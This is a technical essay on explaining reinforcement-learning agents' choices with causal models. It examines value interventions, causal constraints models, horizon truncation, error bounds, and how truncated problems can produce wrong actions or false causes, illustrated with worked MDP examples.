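When we set $V(\text{broken})$ to 55 in the workshop, a working machine was worth 63.2. But with that value and a repair cost of 14, the Bellman equation makes a broken machine worth only 42.9, not 55. Does this make the intervention meaningless?

The more serious objection to intervening on a value in an SCM is that a value isn't a separate part of the world. It is by definition the expected return, so nobody can change it while leaving all the rewards and probabilities as they are. The fact that the intervention breaks an equation is a weaker objection, because every intervention on an SCM does that.

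One reply is that the intervention stands for a change that somebody could make. A buyer might offer 55 for a broken machine, after which the workshop closes, or repairs might cost about 1.9 instead of 14. Both changes make a broken machine worth 55 and a working one worth 63.2, as in the SCM. In general, we can give any state any value by adding the same amount to the reward of every action available there, and all the other values will then match the SCM's predictions.

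However, a broken machine could be worth 55 for other reasons. If gentle running earned 7.67 instead of 6, a working machine would be worth 76.7 and a broken one 55, but the agent would still run its machine gently. So "it would have run the machine hard if a broken machine had been worth 55" is true only if the value changes because of what happens once the machine is broken. A clearer statement is that the agent would have run the machine hard if repairs had cost less than about 2.9, which is the same threshold expressed as a cost.

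Alternatively, we can take $V(b)$ to be a number stored in the agent's memory, which a programmer can overwrite. The effect of overwriting it depends on whether the agent keeps updating it. Suppose the agent controlling the bus has stored 5.26 and 4.74, and somebody changes $V(b)$ to 0 once. At the next update, $V(a)$ falls to 1 and $V(b)$ returns to 4.74. The error then passes back and forth between the two values, shrinking by a tenth each time, until both return to their original values. For $V(a)$ to stay at 1, somebody has to hold $V(b)$ at 0 permanently. If the override changes over time, we need to model the updates themselves. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) describes one way to do this, the dynamic SCMs of Rubenstein and colleagues, which represent a system's long-run behavior under interventions that vary with time.

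A modeler who finds value interventions meaningless can also rule them out. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) proposes causal constraints models, which list, for each equation, the interventions under which it holds. In one of the paper's examples, supply equals demand unless somebody fixes the price. An ordinary structural equation for $X$ holds unless somebody sets $X$, so SCMs with real-valued variables are a special case. A law of nature holds under every intervention. If we set the pressure and temperature of a gas in a sealed container to values that conflict with the ideal gas law, an SCM returns a state that violates the law, but a causal constraints model has no solution.

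We can treat the Bellman equations as laws of this kind. Setting $V(b)$ to 0 then has no solution, because the equation for $a$ gives $V(a) = 1$ and the equation for $b$ gives $V(b) = 0.9$. But then values can't be causes, because we can't set any of them to something else. As a compromise, we can keep both equations and let the reward at $b$ adjust whenever we set $V(b)$. Setting $V(b)$ to 0 then gives $V(a) = 1$ and a reward of −0.9 at $b$, which is the reward $b$ would need for its value to be 0. Peters and Halpern prove that causal constraints models are exactly as expressive as their own GSEMs.

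Blom and colleagues developed these models for systems that settle into an equilibrium, such as a chemical reaction. In their main example, the total amount of an enzyme, free and bound, never changes, so the final concentrations depend on the initial ones. They prove that no SCM whose variables are the four final concentrations can fully represent this. The agent's calculation also settles into an equilibrium if it starts with guesses and updates them repeatedly. With $\gamma$ below 1, the initial guesses don't affect the result, so an SCM is enough.

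With $\gamma = 1$, the initial guesses can affect the result. Suppose neither stop earns anything, and each update moves both values halfway towards the right-hand sides of their Bellman equations. Guesses of 2 and 4 become 3 and 3 and stay there, while guesses of 10 and 20 become 15 and 15. The Bellman equations require only that the values be equal. A causal constraints model can add the constraint that they have the same sum as the initial guesses, as long as nobody sets either value. If somebody holds $V(b)$ at 7, this constraint no longer applies, and $V(a)$ approaches 7 from any starting point. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't yet have a graph that is as easy to read as an SCM's.

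## Cutting the problem off after a fixed number of steps

A causal model that keeps its loops gives exact answers, but we have to solve the whole MDP again for every candidate cause we test. Truncation avoids this by replacing the infinite-horizon problem with one that stops after $H$ steps. This removes the loops and allows a faster search for causes. It also introduces an error, but we can bound the error in the agent's values and sometimes show that it doesn't change the agent's choice of action.

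### Copying each state once per step

For problems that really end after $h$ steps, Nashed and colleagues use the exact construction described earlier, which gives each state a separate copy for every step. They attach the original transition probabilities and rewards to each pair of successive steps. If the workshop starts with a working machine, it needs $2h+1$ states, one at the start and two after each shift.

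They also prove that the resulting graph preserves the cause-effect relationships in the agent's reasoning. The proof maps each variable in the new graph to a state in the original one and relies on a result about finite Bayesian networks. This step is doubtful when the original graph has loops, because a Bayesian network can't have any. But the conclusion still holds, because the values at each step of a finite-horizon problem depend only on rewards, probabilities and the values one step later, and the layered graph contains exactly those equations.

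The construction also copies the rewards, so with two shifts left in the workshop, the single number in the MDP for the hard-running reward becomes two variables in the layered graph. Changing one of them differs from changing both. With $\gamma = 0.9$, running the machine gently first returns 15 and running it hard first returns 8.2. If the reward for hard running rose in the first shift only, the agent would run the machine hard first once that reward exceeded 16.8. If it rose in both shifts, it would have to exceed about 22.4, because a higher reward in the second shift is a reason to keep the machine working until then.

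### Searching for causes layer by layer

The exact search starts at the action and moves outward one layer at a time. For each set of variables in the nearest layer, it records which values would undo the action and which would preserve it, with the layer's other variables set to various values. In the next layer, it looks for changes that would produce one of the recorded values. It doesn't have to go back to the action, because variables farther away affect the action only through the layers in between.

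With two shifts left in the workshop, the nearest layer contains the values of a working and a broken machine after the first shift, 10 and −14. The agent would run the machine hard if these values differed by less than about 8.9, so the search looks for second-shift rewards that would bring the difference below that. If the repair earned 2 instead of costing 14, the difference would be 8. The cost of the repair is therefore a cause of the gentle running, provided the modeler allows such a large change.

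The search, based on a 2006 theorem by Eiter and Lukasiewicz, finds all weak causes among the candidates. A further step sorts these by size and discards any that contain a smaller one, leaving the actual causes. Before the search, one can remove variables that don't lie on any path from the candidates to the action.

All the candidates must be in the same layer, so the search can test a higher reward for hard running in one shift but not in both at once. A modeler could get around this by adding a single variable for the reward and passing its value through every layer.

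### Labeling states by distance

For infinite-horizon problems, Nashed and colleagues use a different, approximate construction. It starts from the graph with loops, which has one value per state, and doesn't make any copies:

1. Label each state with the smallest number of actions that can take the agent there from its present state.
2. Cut off the states that are more than $h$ actions away.
3. Keep an arrow only if it leads from a state farther away to a nearer one.

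A state's successor can be at most one action farther away than the state itself. Each remaining arrow therefore leads from one layer to the next, forming a layered causal graph.

In the workshop, a working machine has distance 0 and a broken one has distance 1. The arrow from $V(\text{broken})$ to $V(\text{working})$ remains, but the arrows from $V(\text{working})$ to itself and to $V(\text{broken})$ are removed. So the graph includes the possibility that the machine breaks, but not that it keeps working or that a repair restores it. Gentle running always leaves the machine in the same state, so all of its transitions are missing from the graph.

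Increasing $h$ doesn't restore the lost moves. Both states are within one action of the start, so the graph for $h = 50$ is the same as for $h = 1$. With $n$ states, every state the agent can reach is at most $n-1$ actions away, so the graph stops changing at $h = n-1$ or earlier. For a robot on a grid, the graph similarly omits every move that takes the robot back toward the start, leaves it where it is, or takes it to a square at the same distance from the start. The construction keeps every move only if each possible move within $h$ steps leads farther from the start, in which case there were no loops to remove.

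In Nashed and colleagues' 2022 version of the framework, variables beyond $h$ lose their incoming arrows but stay in the graph as leaves, so we can still ask what the agent would have done if a distant state had been worth more. The text of the 2025 version describes the same treatment, but its pseudocode deletes the variables and all their arrows. Neither version specifies what number an equation should use in place of a missing input.

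We can avoid these problems by first stopping the process after $H$ steps and then applying the copying construction to the shortened problem. This preserves every return to a state that occurs during those $H$ steps, and a larger $H$ brings the values closer to the true ones. From here on, "truncation" means this method.

### How many steps are enough

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and $R_{max}$, and we count nothing after $H$ steps. Let $V_H(s)$ be the best expected return over those steps and $V^*(s)$ the true optimal value. Then

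$$V_H(s) \;\le\; V^*(s) \;\le\; V_H(s) + \sum_{t=H}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_{max} \;=\; V_H(s) + \frac{\gamma^H R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The first inequality holds because later rewards are never negative, so an agent that follows the best $H$-step plan and then acts arbitrarily earns at least $V_H(s)$. The second holds because no policy can earn more than $V_H(s)$ in the first $H$ steps or more than $R_{max}$ at any later step. If rewards can be negative but never exceed $R_{max}$ in absolute value, the error can be positive or negative, but its size has the same limit.

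To keep the error within $\varepsilon$, we therefore need

$$H \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\big(R_{max}/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, this gives:

| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Steps for an error of 0.01 | Steps for an error of 1% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 | 4,603 |

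Each additional 9 in the discount factor, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies the required number of steps by at least ten. Reducing the error adds fewer steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, making the error ten times smaller takes only about 22 more.

### What a long horizon costs

Building a graph with 917 layers is easy, but searching it for causes may not be. Nashed and colleagues' 2022 version gives a worst-case running time for the layered search of

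$$2^{|\mathcal{V}|}\,|D(\mathcal{V})|^2\,k$$

where $k$ is the number of layers, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of variables and $|D(\mathcal{V})|$ is the number of ways to assign values to them. The 2025 version has a looser bound, which grows with $2^{3|\mathcal{V}|}$ for each layer.

How fast the computation grows with the horizon depends on what we include in $\mathcal{V}$. Suppose we want to explain the workshop's choice by its three rewards (for gentle running, hard running and repair), each of which can take five values. If we search one layer at a time, the 2022 formula gives 125,000 operations per layer, or about 8 million for 66 layers and 1.4 billion for 11,508, so the number of operations grows only in proportion to the horizon. But if a cause may combine rewards from different steps, $\mathcal{V}$ contains almost 200 variables for 66 steps, and we have more than $10^{59}$ sets of them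 to consider.

Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds look completely intractable, but they say that the search takes much less computation in practice. In most MDPs, each state leads to only a few others, so one can prune much of the graph before the search begins. One can also limit how many other variables the search may change along with a candidate cause, which roughly amounts to ignoring causes with low responsibility.

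For explanations based on future states, they replace the search for causes with a beam search. From the present state, the algorithm looks at all possible next states, scores each one, and keeps the $m$ highest. It then does the same from those states, until it reaches depth $h$. If all values have the same sign, the score of a next state $s'$ is

$$I(s,s') = \frac{|V(s')\,T(s,\pi(s),s')|}{|V(s)|}$$

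where $\pi(s)$ is the action that the policy prescribes. The cost grows only in proportion to $h$, because the algorithm never follows more than $m$ states at a time.

However, the score measures a state's contribution to the agent's prospects, not its effect on the agent's choice. When the workshop agent runs its machine gently, a working machine scores 1 and a broken machine scores 0, because the policy never leads to a breakdown. Yet the agent runs the machine gently partly because a broken machine has low value. Nashed and colleagues note that the search can miss a bad state that the agent avoids on its way to a good one, and they suggest saving the results from every intermediate depth. This doesn't help in the workshop, where a broken machine scores 0 at every depth.

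Nashed and colleagues never vary $h$ in their experiments, so their results don't show how large it should be or how much a list of causes changes with it. The timing tests vary the number of state features from 2 to 8 and the number of values per feature from 2 to 20. Other tests vary the number of samples, the definition of cause and the problem, such as landing a spacecraft or playing blackjack. These tests explain a fixed policy by features of the present state, so they don't involve the horizon. The case study includes a beam search, but they don't report its depth.

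### When the first action is right

To explain a single action we don't need accurate values, as long as the truncated problem leads to the same action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true value of taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards, and let $Q_H(s,a)$ be the same for the truncated problem. With rewards between 0 and $R_{max}$, the two differ by at most the tail, $\gamma^H R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, and $Q_H$ is never the larger. Suppose the best action $a$ beats every alternative $b$ by more than the tail. Then

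$$Q_H(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a) - \frac{\gamma^H R_{max}}{1-\gamma} \;>\; Q^*(s,b) \;\ge\; Q_H(s,b)$$

so the truncated problem has the same best action. The argument also works in reverse. If one action leads by more than the tail in the truncated problem, it must be the best in the infinite one, and we can check this without knowing any true values. When rewards can be negative, we replace $R_{max}$ with the difference between the largest and smallest rewards.

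In the workshop, rewards range from −14 to 10, and gentle running leads by 5. The condition is $240 \cdot 0.9^H < 5$, which holds from 37 steps onwards. The tail affects the choice only if the two actions leave the agent in states of different value. The true values of a working and a broken machine differ by 20, so the weaker condition $20 \cdot 0.9^H < 5$ is enough, and it holds from 14 steps onwards. The truncated agent actually makes the right choice at every horizon of 2 steps or more, so both conditions are much stricter than necessary.

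*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), by Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, defines the effective planning window as the smallest $W$ at which choosing actions by their $W$-step values always gives an optimal policy. The definition is for finite problems without discounting, but the idea also applies here, and the workshop's window is 2.

A horizon slightly longer than the window can still give the wrong action. Suppose one plan earns rewards of 0, 2, 0, 2 and another earns 0, 1, 2, 0, with nothing afterwards. The first plan is better overall and over the first two steps, but the second is better over the first three. A longer horizon is guaranteed not to reverse the choice only if the lead is larger than the tail.

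Finding the causes of an action involves changing rewards or probabilities and checking whether the action changes, so the truncated problem has to give the right action in each altered model as well as in the original. As a model approaches the point where the agent would switch actions, the best action's lead over the next best shrinks to zero, and the number of steps needed to identify the best action grows without limit.

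### What to assume at the cutoff

So far, every state in the truncated problem has had a terminal value of 0. A broken machine is therefore worth as much as a working one after the last shift, so an agent with one shift left runs the machine hard.

The opposite choice is to use the true optimal values as the terminal values. The truncated problem then gives the right values and the right action for every $H$, even $H = 1$, because a single step with these terminal values is just the Bellman equation. But we have to solve the infinite-horizon problem to find these values, and solve it again each time a search for causes changes a reward or a probability.

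Estimated terminal values fall between these two cases. If no terminal value is off by more than $e$, no value at the start is off by more than $\gamma^H e$. In the workshop, bringing the value of a working machine within 1% of 60 takes 43 steps if the terminal values are 0, but 16 steps if they are 57 and 38, which is 5% too low. Only differences between terminal values affect the choice of action, so an error that is the same for every state doesn't change it.

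The choice of terminal values also affects what can count as a cause. If they are fixed at 0, nothing beyond the cutoff can explain the action. If they are variables, we can change them, so an explanation can include a distant state without the steps that make it valuable.

Planning algorithms often use estimated terminal values for the same reason. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a planner sums the discounted rewards over a short horizon and a learned estimate of the long-term value at the end. On one test problem, a horizon of 5 steps did much better than a horizon of 1, with more reward and fewer interventions by the safety mechanism. A horizon of 9 eventually did no better than 5. The learned estimates were evidently too inaccurate for a single step to be enough, but a few steps made up for their errors.

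Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan's results also suggest that counting rewards after the cutoff helps. They compare the effective planning window with their own measure, the effective horizon, which is based on an algorithm that does count those rewards. The effective horizon was smaller in 82% of their test problems.

### Short horizons and inaccurate models

A shorter horizon can be better for an agent that has estimated its model of the world from data, because the further ahead it plans, the more its plan depends on the estimate. When the workshop knew only that the chance of a breakdown was between 0.4 and 0.6, the value of running the machine hard forever was uncertain by about 20 points. The same uncertainty changes the value by only about 4 points over two steps, and not at all over one.

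Jiang and colleagues analyzed this effect in 2015. They shortened the horizon by lowering the discount factor used for planning, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps instead of a sharp cutoff. According to *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they found that intermediate discount factors worked best and that the best value increased as the model became more accurate.

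The bound on the agent's loss has two parts, one for ignoring the distant future and one for errors in the model. The second part vanishes as the data increase. In an example from *Mitigating Planner Overfitting*, the bound is smallest at a discount factor of 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples, and at the full discount factor only with more than 900,000. These figures come from a worst-case bound, so they don't mean that an agent with 40,000 samples should ignore the future. Simulations in *POMRL* (2022), which covers agents that learn a series of tasks, show the same pattern with 5 to 50 samples per task.

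Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, divide the loss differently. They start from the Blackwell discount factor $\gamma_B$, above which further increases no longer change the best policy. In the workshop this is 0.4, so an agent with the correct model gains nothing from planning with 0.9 instead of 0.5. The bias is the loss from planning with a discount factor $\gamma$ below $\gamma_B$ on the true model, and the variance is the further loss from using an estimated model. They prove that the total is at most

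$$\kappa\,\frac{\gamma_B-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}\left[\frac{\delta/2}{1-\gamma_B(1-\delta/2)} + \frac{\hat\delta/2}{1-\gamma_B(1-\hat\delta/2)}\right] + \hat\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest difference in value between two states. $\delta$ measures how differently the short-sighted and far-sighted policies move the process where their actions differ, and $\hat\delta$ does the same for the policies from the true and estimated models. $\hat\varepsilon$ is the loss from using the estimated model, measured with the short-sighted discount factor. If actions barely affect which state comes next, $\delta$ and $\hat\delta$ are small and planning short-sightedly loses little value.

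In the bound, the factor multiplying $\hat\varepsilon$ grows as $\gamma$ falls, so a shorter horizon helps the agent only if $\hat\varepsilon$ falls faster than that factor grows. With known rewards, $\hat\varepsilon$ is 0 when $\gamma = 0$, because the agent then doesn't use the transition probabilities.

Lefebvre and Durand tested their ideas on 10,000 random MDPs with ten states each. They merged the states into fewer and fewer observations to make the agent's view of the state less precise. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell, and when the agent couldn't distinguish any states, a discount factor of 0 was enough. The average bias was only a few percent of the value.

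But this measure can understate the loss from short-sighted planning, because it evaluates policies with the Blackwell discount factor instead of the problem's own. In the workshop, planning with $\gamma = 0.3$ leads to hard running. This loses nothing when evaluated at 0.4, where gentle and hard running are both worth 10, but it loses about 34 of a possible 60 points when evaluated at 0.9.

They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the largest discount factor (0.98) did best. With moderate noise, a smaller one could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These agents learned by trial and error without a model of the cart, so the result concerns noisy observations more than inaccurate models.

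The best horizon can also differ between states. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) had an agent learn how much its model's errors accumulate around each state and plan fewer steps ahead where they accumulate quickly. Their method learned more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

All this is about how an agent should plan, and it doesn't justify shortening the horizon when explaining an agent's choice. If an agent plans five steps ahead because its model is poor, a five-step graph with the agent's own terminal values represents its calculation exactly. If it solved the infinite-horizon problem with the same poor model, both the infinite horizon and the model's errors are part of why it acted that way. An explanation that shortened the horizon to reduce the effect of those errors might describe a better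 agent than the one that made the choice.

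## What a truncated explanation gets wrong

Suppose an agent has solved the infinite-horizon problem, and we truncate the problem only to make its choice easier to explain. The truncated problem may lead to a different action. It may also lead to the same action for different reasons, which is harder to notice.

### A reward that comes too late

An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ comes to a fork and can't turn back later. The left path pays 1 at every step forever. The right path pays nothing for 10 steps and then 2 at every step. The two paths are worth

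$$\text{left: } \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 20, \qquad \text{right: } 0.95^{10}\cdot\frac{2}{1-0.95} \approx 23.95,$$

so the agent goes right.

If we stop after $H$ steps with terminal values of 0, the left path is worth $20(1-\gamma^H)$. The right path is worth 0 up to $H = 10$, because the late reward lies beyond the cutoff, and $40(\gamma^{10}-\gamma^H)$ after that. From $H = 11$ to $H = 31$, the truncated problem includes some of the late reward's payments, but too few to make the right path better. At $H = 20$, for example, the left path is worth 12.83 and the right path 9.61. The truncated agent goes right only when $H$ is at least 32.

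The general error bound is more conservative. The largest possible return here is 40 and the right path is better by 3.95, so the bound guarantees the right action only when at least 46 steps are counted. Someone who knew only the truncated values would need to count 54 steps to be sure of the right action.

*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses the same bound to analyze a learning method that itself plans with an infinite horizon. The analysis requires only that the truncated values be close to the true ones. An explanation must also be right about what the agent would have done if the rewards had been different.

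### The right action for the wrong reasons

If we use the true values as terminal values, the truncated agent goes right at every $H$. For example, when $H = 20$, we assign a value of 20 to the final state on the left path and 40 to the final state on the right path.

Now suppose the late reward had been 1.5 instead of 2. In the real problem, this lowers the value of the right path by about 6.0, which is more than its lead over the left path, so the agent would have gone left. The late reward is therefore a cause of its going right, even by the plain but-for test. In the truncated problem, the change affects only steps 10 to 19 and lowers the value by about 2.4. The other 3.6 should come from a lower terminal value, but we left that at 40, although a path with a reward of 1.5 per step is worth only 30. The truncated agent still goes right, so the late reward appears not to be a cause.

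To change the real choice, the late reward $r$ must fall below 1.67. To change the truncated choice, it must satisfy

$$20(\gamma^{10}-\gamma^{20})\,r + 40\gamma^{20} < 20,$$

which means falling below 1.18. Terminal values of 0 lead to the opposite error. The table gives the late reward at which the agent switches between the paths:

| Steps counted | Terminal values of 0 | True terminal values, held fixed |
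|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.67 | 1.18 |
| 32 | 1.99 | 1.51 |
| 46 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| No last step | 1.67 | 1.67 |

At 46 steps, the bound guarantees the correct action, but both versions can still give the wrong cause. With terminal values of 0, reducing the late reward to 1.75 seems to make the agent go left, though the real agent would still go right. With terminal values fixed at their true values, reducing the reward to 1.65 seems to make no difference, though the real agent would go left.

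These figures assume that a single variable sets all the late payments. In a layered graph, each payment has its own variable, and the search tests one layer at a time. The payment at step 10 would have to fall from 2 to below −4.6 to change the choice by itself, and any later payment would have to fall further. If the modeler allows only rewards between 0 and 2, no single payment passes the but-for test.

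Fixed terminal values can also make a variable look like a cause when it isn't one. Suppose one price $p$ multiplies every reward on both paths. Changing $p$ never affects the choice in the infinite-horizon problem, because it scales both paths' values by the same factor. In the truncated problem with $H = 20$, the left path is worth $12.83p + 7.17$ and the right path $9.61p + 14.34$, so the agent goes left once $p$ exceeds about 2.23. The price appears to matter only because the terminal values were computed at the old price and don't change with $p$.

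We could correct these errors by updating the terminal values after each change. This is easy at the fork, because the right path's terminal value at $H = 20$ is $20r$, but in most problems it requires solving the infinite-horizon problem again.

With $H = 5$, the model no longer includes the late reward. The right path gives no reward before the cutoff and ends in a state with value 30.95, so the explanation is that the agent went right to reach a state with that value. This explanation is true, and its threshold is correct. The agent would have gone left if the state's value had been less than 25.85, which corresponds to a late reward of 1.67.

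But a single payment of 30.95 on reaching that state would give the same five-step graph, so the truncated explanation can't distinguish it from the steady reward. The difference could matter to the agent. If the path closed after 15 steps, the steady reward would be worth only 5.42 at the fork, while the single payment would still be worth 23.95.

### An artificial last step

The fork requires only one decision, but when the agent has to decide repeatedly, truncation can also change what it plans to do near the cutoff.

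Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has a single state. At each step it can stay for a reward of 1, or leave for a reward of 5 and end the process. Staying forever is worth 10, so the agent never leaves. If the problem instead stops after $H$ steps with a terminal value of 0, the agent leaves at the last step, because leaving earns 5 and staying earns only 1. With two steps left it stays, because staying once and then leaving is worth $1 + 0.9 \cdot 5 = 5.5$, and it stays at every earlier step for the same reason. The best plan is therefore to stay for $H-1$ steps and then leave, however large $H$ is.

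A 50-step plan is worth 9.97, close to the true 10, but it still includes a departure that the real agent never makes. The policy is also no longer stationary, because the agent's action depends on how many steps remain even though its state is always the same. We would have to explain the departure by saying that time was running out, but the real agent has no deadline.

A rough terminal value is enough to keep the agent from leaving at the last step. The agent stays if $1 + 0.9v > 5$, so any terminal value $v$ above about 4.44 works, even though the true value is 10.

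Agents that learn by trial and error show similar end effects. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot called Hopper to move forward as far as possible. When Hopper had a fixed number of steps and could observe how many remained, it learned to jump forward and fall just before time ran out, which gained some distance but would have been a poor way to keep moving. When they instead added the estimated value of the last state to each episode's return, Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million.

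They also give a simpler example, in which an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives −1 at every later step. With a fixed number of steps, the agent should stay until the last one and then jump. With no last step and $\gamma = 0.9$, jumping is worth $1 - 9 = -8$, so the agent should never jump. It plans to jump in the first case only because of the artificial last step.

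Agents can behave quite differently in the same environment depending on how the cutoff is treated. Pardo and colleagues gave agents three steps per episode on a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20. An agent that couldn't observe the remaining time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far to reach in time. An agent that could observe the remaining time stayed put when there wasn't enough of it. An agent trained with terminal values headed for the more rewarding goal.

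When a deadline is real, the remaining time is part of the explanation. In another example from Pardo and colleagues, a car is stuck in a queue, nine places from an exit. It can wait for the queue to move or overtake, which is faster but carries a 10% risk of a collision at each attempt. The car is rewarded only for reaching the exit. With unlimited time and no discounting, it would be sure to get there by waiting, so the deadline is the reason for overtaking. They argue that in such cases the state should include the remaining time.

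If the agent's state doesn't include the time remaining, the agent can mistake the time limit for a random event. An agent that spends all $T$ steps of every episode in its starting state will estimate that the episode ends there with probability $1/T$ per step, while one that always moves away will estimate that it never ends there. An explanation based on these transition probabilities would include a risk that comes from the time limit and the agent's own habits.

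### The same behavior with different causes

An agent can avoid acting on the end of its plan by making a new plan at every step, which is called rolling-horizon control. In *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the controller works backwards to find the best $H$-step policy but uses only that policy's first rule. The paper calls the choice of terminal value a critical issue.

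In the stay-or-leave problem with a terminal value of 0, a controller with $H = 1$ leaves at once, but one with $H = 2$ or more never leaves. The longer-horizon controller replans at every step, and each new plan puts leaving at the last step of the horizon.

A two-step controller therefore behaves like the infinite-horizon agent, but for different reasons. It stays because its plan is to leave at the next step, for a total reward of 5.5. If leaving later earned no reward, it would leave now, because two steps of staying are worth only 1.9. The infinite-horizon agent would stay in either case, so the later reward for leaving is a cause of the controller's staying but not of the agent's. A two-step graph correctly explains the controller's behavior but not the agent's, even though an observer who only saw them stay could not tell them apart.

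This particular false cause disappears with a longer horizon. Staying for seven steps is worth 5.22, more than the 5 for leaving, so from $H = 7$ onwards the truncated agent would stay even if leaving later gave no reward.

### When the graph drops the loop

Distance labeling, the other construction for infinite-horizon problems, keeps an arrow only if it leads from a farther state to a nearer one. In the stay-or-leave problem, staying leads back to the same state, so distance labeling would remove its arrow. That arrow is already missing from the original graph, because the general-purpose algorithm Nashed and colleagues use to build the graph never draws an arrow from a variable to itself.

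The Bellman equation is $V = \max\{1 + 0.9V,\; 5\}$. Without the arrow, the $V$ on the right-hand side has no source, and the result depends on what we put in its place:

- With 0, staying is worth 1 and the agent leaves immediately, whatever the search depth.
- With the true value of 10, the agent correctly stays. But the reward for staying would then have to fall below −4 before the agent left, whereas the real agent would leave if it fell below 0.5.

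Ordinary truncation does better here. For $H \geq 2$, it gives the right first action and the right threshold of 0.5, even with a terminal value of 0.

At the fork, distance labeling keeps the ten steps that lead to the late reward but counts that reward only once. If we replace missing inputs with 0, the right path is worth 1.20 and the left path is worth 1.95, with one reward for taking it and one at the next step. The agent therefore goes left at any depth.

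How much the missing arrows matter depends on the problem. For a robot that rarely retraces its steps, they might account for little of the value, but in the stay-or-leave problem they account for 9 of the 10 points.

### Average reward and unlimited delays

Discounting at least guarantees that some horizon is long enough. Suppose the right path at the fork gives no reward for $D$ steps instead of 10. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the real agent goes right only if $D$ is at most 13, because a longer delay discounts the higher reward too much. A truncated problem with 71 steps and terminal values of 0 gives the correct action for every $D$.

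An agent that maximizes its average reward should go right however long the delay $D$, because the right path averages 2 per step in the long run and the left path averages 1. But over $H$ steps, the left path earns $H$ and the right path earns $2(H-D)$, or nothing if $H \le D$. The truncated agent therefore goes right only if $H > 2D$. With 1,000 steps and a delay of 600, it would earn 1,000 on the left and 800 on the right, so it goes left. Whatever $H$ we choose, a delay longer than $H/2$ makes the agent choose the wrong action.

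Even when $H$ is long enough to predict the right action, a truncated explanation can give the wrong causes. With $D = 10$ and $H = 100$, the right path earns 180 and the left path earns 100. If the first 41 payments on the right path failed to arrive, that path would earn only 98, and the truncated agent would go left. The real agent would still go right, because the long-run average would still be 2. Changing finitely many payments doesn't affect that average, just as changing finitely many outcomes doesn't affect whether a tail event occurs.

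A large enough terminal value for the right path would correct the action. But we would already have to know which path has the higher average to know which one should get it.

Average-reward problems with more structure are less troublesome. *Average cost optimal control under weak ergodicity hypotheses* (2019) considers controllers that minimize long-run average cost. It assumes, roughly, that the cost of each step is at least a fixed fraction of the cost of returning the system to its normal range. Under this assumption, every such problem has a number $N_0$ such that planning at least $N_0$ steps ahead keeps the system stable.

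This doesn't contradict the fork example, because $N_0$ depends on the problem and no single value works for every problem. A controller that keeps the system stable also doesn't necessarily have the lowest average cost, and at the fork the agent can never recover from a bad choice.

### A robot that never stops repairing itself

In the case study by Nashed and colleagues, a robot is three steps from breaking down, and its four goals have rewards of 80, −50, −40 and 100. When the reward for a repair is 2 instead of −1, the robot has an incentive to repair itself forever. It does so, and the reward at goal 1 stops being a cause of its going left.

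This explanation depends on the repairs continuing forever. If the robot can repair itself at every step, endless repairs are worth $2/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds an immediate 80 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.975. Over a fixed number of steps with terminal values of 0, the robot would do better to stop repairing itself early enough to collect the 80.

A simplified example shows how truncation can change the causes. Let $\gamma = 0.99$ and ignore travel time. On the left, the robot can gain 2 points per step by repairing itself, or end the process by entering goal 1 for 80 points. On the right, it can end the process by collecting 60 points. Repairing itself forever is worth 200 points, so the robot goes left, and it would do so even if goal 1 were worth −100.

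If this problem is truncated after 20 steps, the best plan is to go left, make 19 repairs and then enter goal 1, for a total of 100.9. Goal 1 contributes 66.1 of this, and if its reward were less than about 30.5, the robot would go right. The reward at goal 1 is therefore a cause of the robot's choice in the truncated problem but not in the original one. If the problem is truncated after 36 or more steps, the repairs alone are worth more than 60, so the reward at goal 1 is no longer a cause of the choice, but the best plan still ends at goal 1.

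Truncation also makes it harder to recognize that the objective is badly specified. An engineer who saw 19 repairs followed by a visit to the goal might conclude that the robot was too cautious about breaking down, and miss that it would never reach the goal. Comparing this plan with a 40-step plan would give a useful warning, because the longer plan contains 39 repairs, so each extra step is another repair.

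### Keeping explanations short

An explanation can be short without a short horizon. Even if people want short explanations and hardly care about rewards hundreds of steps away, we can find the causes first and then leave out the distant ones if they turn out not to matter. Truncation leaves them out before anyone has checked. At the fork with $H = 5$, it removes the late reward, which is the main reason for going right.

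Truncation doesn't necessarily make an explanation shorter either. The single sentence "The right path gives twice as much reward after ten steps" describes an infinite future, while a 46-step layered graph of the same problem has 36 separate copies of the late reward.

Evidence on which explanations people prefer is limited. In one study by Nashed and colleagues, about 200 people watched clips of a simulated self-driving car and ranked seven explanations of each maneuver by how well they would help someone understand it. They preferred explanations from the causal method to those from simpler rules of thumb. In one example, the rule-of-thumb explanation for a move to the right lane was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was an estimated two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

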